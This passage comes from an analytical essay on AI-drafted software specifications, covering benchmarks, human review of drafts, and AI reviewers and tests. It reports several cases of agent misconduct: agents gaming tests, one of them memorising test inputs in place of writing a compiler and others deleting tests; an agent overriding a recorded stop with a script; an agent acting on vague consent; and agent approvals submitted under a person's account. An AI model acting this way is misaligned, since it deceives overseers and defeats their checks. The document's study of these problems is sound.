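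On the issues, the specs were more often too strict or broken. Many failures came from specs that did not connect properly to the rest of the project's code. Others came from specs that fitted one way of writing the program and rejected other correct ways. A broken spec tends to reject everything, including the faulty program, so the percentages for rejecting invalid tests on issues probably overstate how well the models did.

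### What the 20.2% does and does not measure

The best model passed on only 20.2% of the issues, but the scoring is strict. If a spec had a 99% chance of judging each of 100 independent tests correctly, it would have only about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of judging them all correctly. Real tests are not independent, but the calculation shows that a spec can fail the benchmark and still be mostly right.

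Chen and colleagues also compared writing specs with writing code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resolved 77.2% of the same issues when asked to repair the program, so it repaired many programs whose correct behaviour it could not specify. They conclude that strong coding performance does not necessarily reflect deep understanding of what a program should do. The comparison is rough because the repair figures come from the companies that made the models. The projects are also public, so a model could have seen some of the repairs during training.

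The benchmark also misses some invented requirements, because each exercise stores only one correct answer per input. For example, a spec that wrongly required the smaller position first would pass whenever the stored answer was in that order, as positions 1 and 2 are.

The benchmark's most important limit for the incompleteness thesis is that it doesn't test for unspoken wishes. The models had a written description, and for the issues they also had the code, so the results show them failing to specify behaviour that was mostly stated or recoverable. The head of sales needs a specification that also covers unstated wishes. All 15 models date from 2025, and newer ones probably do better, but Claude Sonnet 5, the best model in Qian and colleagues' test, still missed obligations in short written requirements.

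A faulty spec can still help someone pick a better program, even if it doesn't exclude every bad one. In a further experiment, the small model Qwen3-8B wrote ten solutions to each exercise and a spec for it. The researchers ranked the solutions by how well they met the spec on five inputs that the model had also generated. Choosing the top-ranked solution gave a correct program 62.2% of the time, compared with 59.4% for a random choice, even though fewer than 6% of this model's specs passed the benchmark.

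### WiseSpec and the gaps that existing code can fill

Sometimes a request leaves out information that the project's code contains. *WiseSpec* (Tian, 2026) presents an agent that looks for such information before writing any code.

The agent starts from the task description and follows connections through the program, collecting relevant code. It organizes what it finds into requirements under nine main headings and seventeen subheadings, from the overall architecture to small implementation details. It then generates code and tests from these requirements and runs them. If any test fails, the agent decides whether the requirements contain a conflict, an omission or an ambiguity, and revises them. It keeps the best version so far and records revisions that did not help, so that it can try something else.

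Tian tested WiseSpec with DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen-Plus on 100 tasks from each of three collections of real software issues. He reports an average improvement of 13.17%, which is the average of WiseSpec's percentage-point gains over three other agents. Two of those agents were much weaker than the third, Claude Code. The table compares WiseSpec only with Claude Code.

| Tasks resolved, out of 100 | Claude Code | WiseSpec |
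|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite, DeepSeek | 36 | 39 |
| SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek | 46 | 51 |
| SWE-bench Pro, DeepSeek | 24 | 35 |
| SWE-bench Lite, Qwen | 26 | 28 |
| SWE-bench Verified, Qwen | 33 | 37 |
| SWE-bench Pro, Qwen | 20 | 26 |

The average gain over Claude Code is about 5 tasks in 100. With a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, WiseSpec raised the result on SWE-bench Pro from 53% to 56%. If this run also used 100 tasks, the difference is three tasks, which could easily be due to chance.

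Some of WiseSpec's advantage may come from producing usable changes more reliably rather than from better requirements. An agent's answer counts only if its changes can be applied to the existing code without a technical error. WiseSpec's could be applied for 93% to 100% of the tasks, and Claude Code's for 72% to 89%. Among these usable answers, WiseSpec's were less often correct than Claude Code's in four of the six comparisons. On SWE-bench Lite with DeepSeek, for example, 39 of WiseSpec's 100 usable answers were correct, compared with 36 of Claude Code's 72. However, Claude Code may have failed to give a usable answer mainly on the hardest tasks, which would make its remaining answers look better.

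WiseSpec also generates its tests from the same requirements they are meant to check, so a mistake in the requirements can carry over into the tests. The method can plausibly reveal how a project stores dates or names the sales manager role, but not why the head of sales wants her file.

### How drafts compare with the work of experts

Qian and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 5 did much better with the researchers' specs than with its own, which is close to a direct comparison of AI and expert specs.

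Experts also collect requirements by talking to clients. Breaux and Singhal cite an evaluation in which AI agents interviewed virtual clients, which were also AI agents, and made mistakes similar to those of human interviewers. This suggests that an AI interviewer can take over some of the work without doing it much worse. But while a simulated client can withhold a fact that its designers gave it, it lacks the unspoken knowledge that people gain from years at a company. The evaluation therefore can't show how an AI interviewer would deal with the sales team's habit of skipping the founder's relatives.

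Another study in the survey compared features from app stores with features that language models had generated, and found that the models could provide useful ideas for new kinds of app. This supports the claim that models are good at thinking of possibilities, though a useful idea is not necessarily a particular client's requirement.

Breaux and Singhal also describe how generated requirements come to contain guesses. A user story might mention only that a manager exports customer records. A model that expands it into a full scenario has to assume which data exist and how they depend on each other. The original story doesn't include these assumptions, so comparing the two texts cannot show whether the assumptions are right. According to the survey, most research on generating requirements does not study what happens when someone uses the generated document.

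Outside software, researchers have used AI to check whether data processing agreements are complete. These contracts govern how one company handles personal data for another. European privacy law lists much of what they must contain, so a checker can compare a contract with a list that experts have already drawn up. Nobody has drawn up such a list for feedback that helps a student understand a grade, so a checker can only judge whether the criteria for that feedback resemble other criteria.

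### Whether agents notice missing information and ask

Agents could avoid many wrong guesses by asking questions, but Atlassian's *spec driven development with rovo dev* claims that they often don't. An agent asked to "implement user permissions" may guess a plausible solution without asking whether some permissions should expire. Atlassian, which sells a coding agent, uses this to argue for planning first but doesn't measure how often it happens.

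People who use a structured workflow report better behaviour from agents. In Fred Hutch's *Spec-Driven Development with spec-kit* (2026), a computational biology group describes an agent that asks clarifying questions and works through edge cases. Without this help, the group considers written criteria too tedious for its small projects. It also claims that once the spec exists, the agent can "just execute without feedback", but this is true only of decisions that the questions covered. The group may also be unusually able to answer the agent's questions, because people who write software in a research lab often know exactly what it is for.

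Asking about everything would be a mistake too. An agent should ask when the expected loss from guessing exceeds the cost of the question, that is, when

*p* × *L* > *c*,

where *p* is the chance that the guess is wrong, *L* is the loss if it is, and *c* is the cost of asking. Suppose a question takes the head of sales one minute. If the agent has a 20% chance of being wrong about deleted customers, and a mistake would take an hour to put right, guessing costs 12 minutes on average and the agent should ask. If it has a 50% chance of choosing an order for the columns that she dislikes, but she can fix that in 30 seconds, guessing costs 15 seconds and the agent should get on with the work.

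The agent doesn't know *L*, however. A mistake about deleted customers wastes an hour if the client is studying the figures, but does far more harm if she sends a mailing to everyone in the file. An agent that knows little about the client is therefore also bad at judging which questions are worth asking her. Researchers could measure this by removing one decision at a time from a complete request and recording whether the agent asks about the missing decision, guesses it or overlooks it. They would also need to include some complete requests, because otherwise an agent that always asks would get a perfect score.

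Punnen tried Spec Kit and found the clarification step the most useful. But according to Fernandes, Punnen also warned that each menu of answers is really a design proposal.

### Where invented numbers come from

Punnen's five-minute limit shows how an invented requirement can be used against a better design once it has a label. In Fernandes's second-hand account, the agent recorded the limit as success criterion SC-008. The project had to query about 23 billion height measurements, spread over 1,756 map tiles. A better design required converting the data first, but the agent objected that the conversion "blows past SC-008". According to Punnen, that design fitted everything else in the spec, and the only change the spec needed was to an arbitrary number.

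Fernandes points out that GitHub describes the principles in a project's constitution as immutable but does not say the same of success criteria. Even so, the agent had treated its own guess as a fixed limit.

He got an invented requirement himself when he asked Spec Kit for the principles of a small Python program and told it he had no strong constraints. One of the three principles it wrote allowed outside libraries only if they removed more complexity than they added. He could not tell why the agent had included it, but GitHub's published principles for the method also include keeping dependencies to a minimum. An invented requirement may therefore reflect the preferences of the people who made the tool.

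Some tools also encourage agents to supply numbers. The scoring guide in Tessl's *Closing the intent-to-code chasm*, a kit for spec-driven development, awards an agent's spec 8 points if at least one success criterion contains something measurable, such as a number, a percentage or an explicit condition. It also allows at most three "NEEDS CLARIFICATION" markers, and the agent should make reasonable assumptions about the rest. An agent that recognised all ten open decisions in the export request could mark only three, and would have to guess the other seven or leave them out.

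In another test from the same kit, Tessl awards 10 points if the agent warns that success criteria lack measurements. These rules usefully discourage vague criteria, but if the client never gave a number, the easiest way for an agent to comply is to make one up.

The kit does guard against one kind of invention. Tessl awards 12 points if the plan contains no "phantom requirements", meaning features that the spec doesn't describe. In a vehicle-tracking system, these might include driver scoring that nobody asked for. The check compares the plan with the spec, so it would not catch a feature or threshold that the agent had already invented in the spec.

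### Why an invented number is harder to notice than a blank

If the draft had "large exports: to be decided", the head of sales would see that someone still had to decide. With 10,000 already filled in, she reads an answer before she has thought about the question. The number also looks measured, because people usually have a reason for choosing an exact limit. Breaux and Singhal cite research in which people trusted a text more when it took less effort to read, whether or not it was valid, and a round number in a tidy sentence is easy to read.

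The number also becomes harder to question as the work goes on. The plan repeats it, the agent builds a background process around it, and the tests check for it. By then 10,000 appears in several documents, but it came from the same guess each time. People discussing the design may argue about how to meet the limit without asking whether anyone needs it.

An informed reader can at least challenge an exact number. The head of sales, for example, knows roughly how many customers she has. Few people know even roughly how long it should take to process 180 GB of elevation data, so a figure of five minutes is much harder to challenge.

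Punnen advises treating generated success criteria as guesses until an engineer approves them. Fernandes suggests giving each principle a date and a reason so that someone can replace it later.

### Which omissions drafting repairs

AI drafting probably fills many gaps that are common across systems, such as the missing rules for postcodes and for names that begin with an equals sign. The user reports support this, as does the fact that models are trained on many similar programs. But in CodeSpecBench, even the strongest models often failed to exclude invalid behaviour in short, familiar exercises, which is a reason not to rely on AI drafting for this.

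An agent drafting a specification can also fill in missing details if the project's code contains them and the agent looks there. WiseSpec's results suggest a modest benefit, which may be smaller for stronger models.

A draft is unlikely to include facts that only the client knows unless the agent asks the right question and she can answer it. The model may also fill the gap with something false, which makes the gap harder to see. Breaux and Singhal note that models produce more false statements on subjects that are rare in their training data. If the agent hasn't been told about the sales team's exceptions, it may define a customer as any account with an order in the past year. The founder's relatives then stay in the file, and a wrong guess has replaced the omission. Someone who counted the topics the draft covers would record this as an improvement.

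## How closely people read the drafts

If the draft defines "customer" wrongly, the head of sales can still object before anyone builds the export. To do that, she has to open the draft, reach the definition and realise that it leaves the founder's relatives in the file. Defenders and critics of AI drafting disagree about how often people do all three.

### What practitioners report reading

Of the 21 people Agarwal and colleagues interviewed, seven read each spec in full, seven read parts of it or skimmed it, and five left the review mainly to other agents, for example by prompting a different model to look for gaps. The remaining two didn't describe their reading in a way the researchers could classify. The 13 tool users were less thorough than the people who build such tools. Three of the users read specs in full, six read parts or skimmed, and four relied mainly on agents.

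People who read specs in full typically worked in organisations where teams reviewed them together. In one, requirements engineers and stakeholders took part, and in another a tech lead had to approve each spec. Agarwal and colleagues think this setting may explain the difference in how closely people read as much as a person's role does. Someone who expects colleagues to ask about a spec has a reason to know what is in it. But one participant whose specs went to a more senior engineer still left most of the review to agents.

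The study's appendices list the answers by participant, so it is possible to compare how closely people read with where they give their approval.

| What the person approves | Reads in full | Reads partly | Leaves it mainly to agents | Not classified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every phase of each change | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| The spec, after which agents build with little supervision | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
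| A design for the whole system, before any coding | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| No single pattern | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Skimming is riskiest for the ten people in the second row, because the spec is their main chance to correct a wrong guess. Only three of them read it in full. The people in the first row did little better. They approved every phase, but had often read only part of the documents they approved.

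With so few people, these counts can't show how common each habit is. They are also self-reports from volunteers, so they most likely make people look more careful than they are.

### What public repositories record

The 266 repositories in the same study contain little sign of people discussing specs with each other. Of the spec files with a recorded history, 98.3% have a single author, and in 63% of the repositories only one person has ever changed a spec. On GitHub, people can comment on individual lines of a proposed change, called a pull request, before anyone merges it. Agarwal and colleagues found 1,731 such comments on specs, and bots had written 68.5% of them. People wrote the other 545, but only 112 of those started a thread rather than replying in one, or about one for every 330 spec files.

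Most of the files (81.5%) have only one recorded commit, so people also seem to revise specs rarely. If readers often found mistakes in the drafts, one might expect corrections in later commits.

But these records are poor evidence of how closely anyone reads. Someone can study a spec for an hour, find nothing wrong and leave no comment. They can also correct the agent's draft several times before saving it, and then the repository contains only the corrected version. Colleagues may discuss a spec in a meeting or chat. Some projects save specs without a pull request, so there is nowhere to put a line comment. In a wider search of 949 repositories, 368 had no pull request that touched a spec.

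The commit counts leave out commits made before a file was renamed or moved, along with their authors. This affects OpenSpec's archived changes, 95% of which have only one recorded commit, compared with 47% of its capability specs, which stay in place. The 47% figure doesn't measure careful reading either, because OpenSpec itself edits the capability specs when it merges an archived change. Developers can also combine several commits into one, and a second commit may only fix a typo.

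The records therefore support only the conclusion that people seldom leave written comments on each other's specs in public projects. They can't show whether the one recorded author read what the agent wrote.

### More text than attention

Practitioners have to check the spec, the code, and whether the two agree. Interviewees told Agarwal and colleagues that this work had grown beyond what people can review. One found long agent-written specs hard to read and thought human attention was the bottleneck. Another reads every spec in full but gives up on reviewing the code when an agent produces "a thousand lines of changes in one operation".

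Drafts are difficult to check partly because a new spec can conflict with an old one. One interviewee said that even a small change "might be related to 10 other features". A project with 19 specs, the median in part of the sample, has 19 × 18 / 2 = 171 pairs that could contradict each other. A project with twice as many specs has 703. Nobody compares every pair, but a reader has to know which ones matter. Two participants whose specs weren't linked to each other said they missed having links.

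Some tool makers reported the opposite, that specs reduced their mental effort because they now read a short spec instead of the code. The effect of specs on the burden therefore depends partly on whether people read them as well as the code or instead of it. Reading only the spec saves effort only if it is short and people are willing to trust what the agent builds from it.

### Experiments with AI-written plans

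Controlled studies can show more than interviews because the researchers know which plans are faulty. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people who used an AI agent for six everyday tasks, such as booking flights and paying a credit card bill. The agent wrote a step-by-step plan, then carried it out in a simulation. Depending on the condition, people could edit the plan, supervise each action, do both or do neither.

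Three of the six tasks began with an imperfect plan. One possible flaw was a step that covered two actions. A plan with such a step can read well, but the agent turned each main step into a single action, so it could drop one of the two.

The researchers had expected editing a plan to work like debugging and make people more critical. Taking part did help people repair imperfect plans and mistakes in execution, which improved the results. But it didn't make their trust more accurate. Trust counted as accurate when a person trusted a plan that met the highest standard or distrusted one that fell short. The researchers suggest that people trusted the agent when it was wrong because its plans looked plausible. Taking part also took a lot of mental effort and lowered people's confidence, and in some tasks their edits made the plan worse.

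A person can therefore fix some faults in a draft and still wrongly approve the result. The study used GPT-3.5-turbo, already an old model in 2025, and newer agents probably make fewer mistakes in such simple plans. But its participants could compare the plan with a task description that determined the correct result. The head of sales has no such text, though she does know her own business.

Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia*, studied something closer to software specs. They gave 14 programmers, six professionals and eight students, a web application for managing conference submissions. Each programmer added two features in 25-minute sessions. For one feature, they used Claude Code, which wrote a plan for them to review and then built from it. The tasks left many decisions open, such as which users may see a paper's authors, reviewers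 and reviews.

Afterwards the programmers described the rules their program followed, without looking at the code, and the researchers compared each description with what the program did. After working from Claude Code's plan, the programmers were wrong about 12.1% of the rules they described. One participant, for example, thought that unrelated users could see nothing, but the program let them open the paper itself. Another began to have doubts while filling in the survey about Claude Code and admitted, "I was not careful enough to approve the plan."

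Some of the false beliefs counted in the 12.1% may have arisen because the agent departed from a plan that the person had understood correctly, so the figure isn't a rate of missed errors in the plan. It also leaves out rules that people never mentioned, which averaged 2.6 per program with Claude Code. In one example from the study, the owner didn't mention that a list of reviewers was in alphabetical order. Such rules are probably closer to the unstated decisions in the export, since the person may not know that the program contains a choice.

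Neither experiment measured what share of a draft's faults readers notice, so the 60% in the earlier model of remaining errors is still an invented number.

### Approval without reading

Agarwal and colleagues connect partial reading with Lisanne Bainbridge's argument in *Ironies of automation* (1983). When people automate a task, they remain responsible for monitoring it while taking less and less part in it. Yet people often learn to recognise when the work has gone wrong by doing it. Someone reviewing a draft of the export's requirements can approve the sentence about deleted customers without thinking about them, which they would have had to do if they had written the requirements by hand.

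In the extreme case, work may be approved without a person reading it. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes this happening at Bashi AI, a London startup that builds credit-analysis software, where Manji is the technical lead. The company was preparing for a security audit and wanted its records to show that someone other than the author had approved every change to the product. GitHub enforced that rule on the main version of the code from 3 October 2026.

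By the middle of the month, developers and agents had merged 263 changes, not counting automatic updates to outside libraries. Every change had passed the required test and had an approval from an account other than the author's. But for 71 of them, or 27%, the only valid approval was one that an agent had submitted from Manji's account. Of those 71 changes, 57 also carried markers of an agent's work. GitHub recorded all 71 approvals as ordinary approvals by the technical lead.

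Manji made some of the decisions on those 71 changes himself and let an agent pass them on. He left others to agents that he had instructed to criticise the change. He didn't record which were which, so nobody can now tell them apart. The other 192 approvals came from engineers' accounts, but that doesn't prove the engineers read the changes closely. Manji asked two engineers to rate, out of five, the statement that they read and understood every changed line. One gave it 3 and the other 4. The engineer who gave it 3 also has agents read the changes and draft the review, and then checks what they found.

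The study covers one company and concerns code, so it can't show how often agents approve specs, but it does make the word "approved" on a spec less informative. Abdo and Brom (2026), in *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, describe an approval that went wrong before there was a document to review. Their process requires a person to approve each stage, and in one project they used it to revise a technical book. The agent asked whether to keep a chapter's figures or replace them with openly licensed ones. Abdo and Brom replied with a vague request to redo "the changes related to the author, etc." The agent treated this as consent, added four tasks to a list they had already approved, and replaced the figures. They then objected and had the change reversed.

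The same project also shows that a written warning achieves little if nobody reads it. An agent recorded four times that a chapter's text never referred to two of its figures, but Abdo and Brom acted only after reading the chapter and finding the problem themselves.

### Is it rational to read selectively?

Defenders of AI drafting reply that people need to read only the problem statement, the key decisions and the acceptance criteria, and can treat the rest as background for the agent. The tool maker who made this argument to Agarwal and colleagues is one of the seven who read specs only partly.

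The interviews give it some support. Eleven participants set or checked the acceptance criteria themselves, or defined or reviewed the tests. Only two of them described checking the agent's work as hard or unsolved, compared with six of the other ten. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that people may do better to spend their effort on the criteria than on inspecting code line by line. They also note that they can't show that working on the criteria prevented any defects. People whose projects are easy to check may find it easier to write criteria.

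Abdo and Brom had a reviewer agent check each document against a list of typical defects before they saw it. In four projects, the agent reported 75 faults serious enough to block the work, counting repeat reviews. Of these, 43 were in specs or in the short decision records that came before them, and the other 32 were in plans, task lists and records of the work. As a rough estimate, a selective reader who opened only the early documents would have missed more than two fifths of the serious faults.

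Many of the later faults were technical, such as a check that nobody could run as written, and people lose little by skipping those if a machine finds them. But five of the agent's objections concerned tasks that left a decision to whichever agent carried them out. A person needs to see gaps like these, and they were outside the sections that selective readers open. Nobody confirmed that the reported faults were real, so the proportions are only a guide.

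Another difficulty is that a key decision may not look like one. Kasibatla and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a plan stating that authors should not learn who reviewed their papers. Someone who wants fair reviews will probably agree and read on. The statement is correct, but it leaves open whether reviewers may see the authors' names, which even a careful reader could easily miss. Similarly, a reader of the export plan who agrees that deleted customers should stay out of the file may not ask how long the finished file, full of contact details, remains on the server.

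The defence is therefore stronger as advice about where to start than as a reason to stop there.

### Remedies that people have tried

The other half of the experiment by Kasibatla and colleagues is the most direct test of a remedy. For the second feature, the same 14 programmers used Aporia, a tool the researchers built around questions instead of a plan. It asks yes-or-no questions about the feature, such as whether authors should be able to see who reviewed their papers. It shows five questions at a time, with arguments for each answer. It keeps the programmer's answers in an editable list and writes tests for each one.

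| Measure | Claude Code's plan | Aporia's questions |
|---|---|---|
| Described rules that didn't match the program | 12.1% | 4.7% |
| Rules in the program that people didn't describe, per person | 2.6 | 1.7 |

On these averages, Aporia reduced the share of false beliefs by about 61%. The researchers' statistical model, which adjusts for the task and the order of the sessions, estimates the reduction at 79%, with a plausible range of 45% to 92%. The difference in undescribed rules could be due to chance. People also made about three times as many decisions with Aporia, and nine of the 14 said that it raised points they had not thought of. Participants did not report significantly more mental effort with Aporia.

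This is good evidence that a programmer who answers questions understands the result better than one who approves a plan. It is weaker evidence that the software is better, since a person can know exactly what a program does and still have made bad decisions about it. Kasibatla and colleagues can't separate the effect of the questions from that of the list and the tests. Some participants found questions irrelevant, and one called some "too obvious". Both assistants used the same model, so the gain came from how Aporia presented the decisions, not from a more capable agent.

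An older remedy is to give readers something particular to look for. Adam Porter, Lawrence Votta and Victor Basili tested this on requirements documents in a replicated experiment, *Comparing detection methods for software requirements inspections* (1995). According to Abdo and Brom's summary, readers who followed a scenario aimed at one class of defect found more faults than readers who used a general checklist or no set method. This suggests that one person looking only for access problems in the export, and another looking only for trouble with unusual data, could find more than two people who both read the whole draft. The comparison doesn't measure what share of the faults a careful reader finds.

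The engineers at Bashi AI gave a similar account of when their reviews were useful. One told Manji that useful reviews tested a claim against real data, and described finding a test that passed in the official check but failed three times out of five on the engineer's own machine. The other said review mattered when it involved something beyond the proposed change, such as boundary values, and added little when they read the change on its own, "like a model would". These are two people's impressions, but they fit the export, where the 10,000-customer threshold looks wrong only to someone who compares it with the number of customers in the database.

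Asking people to approve more often seems to help much less. At Bashi AI, GitHub cancelled an approval whenever somebody edited the change afterwards. This happened 106 times in under three weeks, and 29 of those edits only brought the change up to date with the main version. People or agents then approved nearly all of the changes again. One engineer described re-approving an unchanged proposal as "close to zero effort". The rule didn't make anyone read more, but it did ensure that each approval applied to the final version, which is useful for an audit.

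Manji recommends giving agents their own accounts and counting only approvals that come from people. That would show who approved a change, but not how carefully they read it. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that tools present the purpose and required behaviour first, and mark any change to an acceptance criterion so that a returning reader can see it. They didn't test either idea. Both would help the head of sales find the line about deleted customers, but asking her a question about it would also require her to choose an answer.

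## Whether AI reviewers and tests can replace a human reader

An AI reviewer can read every line of a spec that a person only skims, and it can reread the whole document after each change. But it can only compare the material it has. It can check the export's spec against the code, the code against the tests, and all three against general knowledge about exports, but it can't check any of them against wishes that the head of sales never wrote down.

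### How one misunderstanding passes every check

Suppose the agent assumes that a customer is any account with an order in the past year. It puts that definition in the spec and writes a database query that selects those accounts. For the test, it creates one account with an order from last month and one with an order from two years ago, and checks that only the recent one reaches the file. The test passes, and another agent confirms that the code matches the spec. But the file includes the founder's relatives, who ordered something in the spring.

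A shared error occurs when several pieces of work contain the same mistake because they come from the same misunderstanding. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, describe a version that begins after the spec is written. An agent misreads the spec and writes both the code and the tests from its misreading, so they agree with each other but not with the spec. Someone who compares the program with the spec can catch that. But if the agent also drafted the spec, it may have misread the original request, and the program can then follow the spec perfectly and still not do what was asked. Sion and April accept this limit, holding that verification can close the gap between a spec and a program but that a person has to judge whether the spec captures what was wanted.

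Adding more reviewers helps only with the errors that some of them would notice. Zietsman (2026), in *The Specification as Quality Gate*, argues that an AI reviewer without an outside standard checks code against itself, and that models with similar training miss the same things. A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose 20% of errors are in a blind spot that all reviewers have, and each reviewer independently misses one in eight of the rest. The share of errors that *n* reviewers all miss is

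0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125^*n*.

Suppose AI reviewers share a blind spot that covers 20% of the problems in a specification. One reviewer might miss 30% of the problems and two might miss about 21%, but no number of reviewers would get below 20%. Researchers would need to measure the actual size of the blind spot, which could be close to 100% for facts known only inside one company.

### Gaming a criterion, and writing one that needs no gaming

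In a shared error, the program does what the agent thought the request meant, whereas in specification gaming, the agent satisfies the written criterion without fulfilling its purpose.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 30 large programming tasks, from a parser for a data format to an operating system kernel. The agents received a spec and a set of visible tests, each of which covered one feature, but they did not see a second set of held-out tests. In the database task, for example, one visible test joined two tables and another grouped the results, while a held-out test did both in one query. The spec already required such combinations, so the held-out tests added no requirements.

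The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but Claude Code's pass rate on the held-out tests was roughly 43 to 48 percentage points lower. The gap was wider for larger programs, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. One agent asked to write a compiler instead produced a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs.

Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as gaming, which is probably an overstatement. The memorised table is plainly a trick, but an agent that builds two features properly and fails to make them work together may just not have finished the work. In both cases, anyone who trusted the visible tests would have thought the program much better than it was.

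An agent that writes its own criteria can pass them without any trick by writing one that almost any program meets. *SpecRL* (2026) describes this problem in training models to write formal specs. A spec that was always true, and so required nothing, could earn a higher score than a serious attempt that failed verification, so the researchers had to score such specs zero. Even with no training score to earn, a coding agent that stops when its own acceptance criteria pass can stop early if it writes a criterion such as "handle unusual characters appropriately". *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) makes the same point about an agent's judgment that its work is complete.

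Criteria that an agent writes for itself also hide evidence of gaming. Sion and April describe ImpossibleBench, a benchmark whose tests contradict the specs, so passing a test reveals that the agent took a shortcut. Some agents deleted tests, and others redefined comparisons such as "equals". If a person wrote the test, the project's history records its deletion, but if the agent wrote a weak test from the start, the history has no stronger version to compare it with, and a reader can't tell gaming from carelessness.

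### How strong are agent-written tests?

A test contains assertions, which compare what the program did with what it should have done. *SWE Atlas* (2026) tested agents' assertions by breaking programs on purpose. In one task, the researchers replaced a function for handling incoming email with an instruction to return zero. GPT-5.4 had written a test for messages the program had seen before, where zero was the correct answer, so its test passed on the broken program too. The agents' tests covered a lot of code but often had weak assertions, and they rarely checked what a program should *not* do. For the export, such an agent might test that the sales manager can click the button without ever testing that an intern can't.

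Tests written by people have the same weakness to nearly the same degree. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) examined tests in open-source projects and classed about 14% of agents' assertions and about 12% of people's as weak, for example because they only check that a result exists. The difference could be larger, because the analysis could not classify 11.58% of the agents' assertions, compared with 1.46% of the human ones. *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests Is Not Weaker Than Human-authored* (2026) reached the conclusion in its title. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) found the evidence on quality inconclusive. Tests rarely lost their assertions during a change. The cases were concentrated in a few projects, and in some of those, tests lost their assertions far more often in changes made with agents.

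However, none of these comparisons measures shared error. The test for keeping a two-year-old account out of the file has a strong, exact assertion, but the definition behind it is wrong.

Existing code can also mislead an agent that writes tests for it. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) cites a study in which models wrote tests from faulty code. The tests inherited the code's faults, and the share of faults they detected fell from 25% to about 14%. A long record of test runs is no sign of quality either. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026), agents ran their new tests an average of 6.45 times on the issues they failed to solve and 4.82 times on the ones they solved. This doesn't mean that testing hurts, since hard issues take more attempts.

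### AI review in seven projects

Abdo and Brom studied AI reviewers in real work by using their own process for nine features in seven projects between September and the end of October 2026. The projects included software, books and a research dossier. Their reviewer agent read each document in a separate session.

In the four projects with surviving reports, the first review flagged a blocking defect in 15 of 20 documents, including every spec and every task list. This suggests that first drafts are seldom ready to use, or that the reviewer flags defects too readily. Its instructions described "no defect found" as the usual answer, but it gave that answer in only 5 of 111 reports. Without an independent check of the findings, both explanations remain possible.

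Most of the blocking defects in specs were ones a reader could recognise without knowing what Abdo and Brom wanted. The reviewer flagged unproven technical claims 15 times and subjective acceptance criteria 11 times. But it also reported six times that a spec included a decision the person hadn't made. It could detect these because the process begins with an interview, in which the agent asks one question per message and records each decision separately, so the reviewer could compare the spec with that record. With such a record for the export, a reviewer could report that nobody had asked for the 10,000-customer threshold. It still couldn't tell whether the number was a good one, but it could refer the question to someone who could.

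A report of no blocking defects was only weak assurance that the document had none. In 30 cases, the main agent had the document reviewed again after such a report, and 6 of the later reviews found a blocking defect. Because the document had changed in between, nobody can tell how many of these defects the earlier reviews had missed. The reviews were also less independent than Abdo and Brom intended. In 39 of the 81 surviving review prompts, the main agent had added its own text, including claims that it had already fixed earlier defects.

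In a separate check after each block of tasks, the main agent compared the files in the project folder with an earlier list to find changes that no task had declared. It recorded undeclared changes in 11 of 247 checks, and any such change was supposed to stop the work.

| Source of the undeclared change | Checks | Times the check stopped work |
|---|---|---|
| Software that synchronises files with cloud storage | 6 | 3 |
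| Changes that Abdo and Brom had requested or authorised | 3 | 0 |
| A command that verified the program | 1 | 0 |
| An agent carrying out a task | 1 | 1 |

Only one of the four stops caught an agent changing something without permission. In another case, the main agent recorded a stop and seconds later ran a script to change the verdict to a pass. The script edited the wrong row, so the stop remained in the log, but the work continued. The same agent ran the checks and judged their results, and Abdo and Brom found that it mostly carried on when it had to decide alone. They suggest that ordinary software should run the checks and enforce the stops, though they haven't tried this.

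### Thirty-one audits of one refactoring

*Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent* describes the most thorough use of machine checking. Its author, Joël Abenhaim, maintains a 717,725-line program in which closing a panel ended the AI request running inside it. He wanted requests to keep running after the panel closed, so that a user could reopen it and find everything as if the panel had never closed.

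The agent drafted a spec, and Abenhaim skimmed it. In 14 refinement cycles, new sessions of the same agent compared the spec with the existing code and made about 85 corrections. The spec grew from covering 110 files to 160 as the agent found parts of the program that depended on the panel staying open. After the agent wrote the code, 17 more cycles compared it with the finished spec and led to 116 corrections. In total, the two rounds fixed 201 defects before any person ran the program. It worked the first time, and Abenhaim saw no bugs in about thirty later sessions. The work took three days and cost $2,430.

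Some later audits found more problems than earlier ones. The fifth check of the code led to 2 corrections and the eighth to 13. The fifteenth led to 10, after five checks with 3 or 4 corrections each. Abenhaim stopped after two checks in a row found nothing, which is safer than stopping after one, but this record gives little reason to think two is enough. The spec was also incomplete after 14 cycles, since the finished change touched 189 files.

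This is one case, reported by the person who makes and sells the agent, and nobody tried the same job another way. The logs are public, but the program's code is not. Still, the result is impressive for a change that he thought would normally require a rewrite.

The repeated checking worked partly because sessions could answer most of the questions by reading the existing code. Any session can look up whether a certain function assumes an open panel, for example. Abenhaim's goal also referred to existing behaviour, because a reopened panel had to look like one that had stayed open. His request described the rest in unusual detail, down to the icon and style of a new stop button. A session can't look up what the head of sales wants in the same way. She is busy, she may give a different answer next week, and on some points she has no preference yet.

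Abenhaim changed one thing after the release, an interface decision. The 31 audits had removed both contradictions and overlooked dependencies, but he revised his preference after the program was finished. The revision affected one file and its tests.

An existing program can be an even better standard when the new one must behave identically. The paper describes how up to 64 agents translated Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, from one programming language to another in 11 days. Bun already had a test suite with a million assertions that didn't depend on the language the code was written in. A feature that hasn't been built yet, such as a new export button, has no such suite.

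### A fresh session or a different model

Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, recommends having a second agent review a change without seeing the conversation that produced it, according to Abenhaim's paper. This is meant to keep the reasoning in that conversation from influencing the review.

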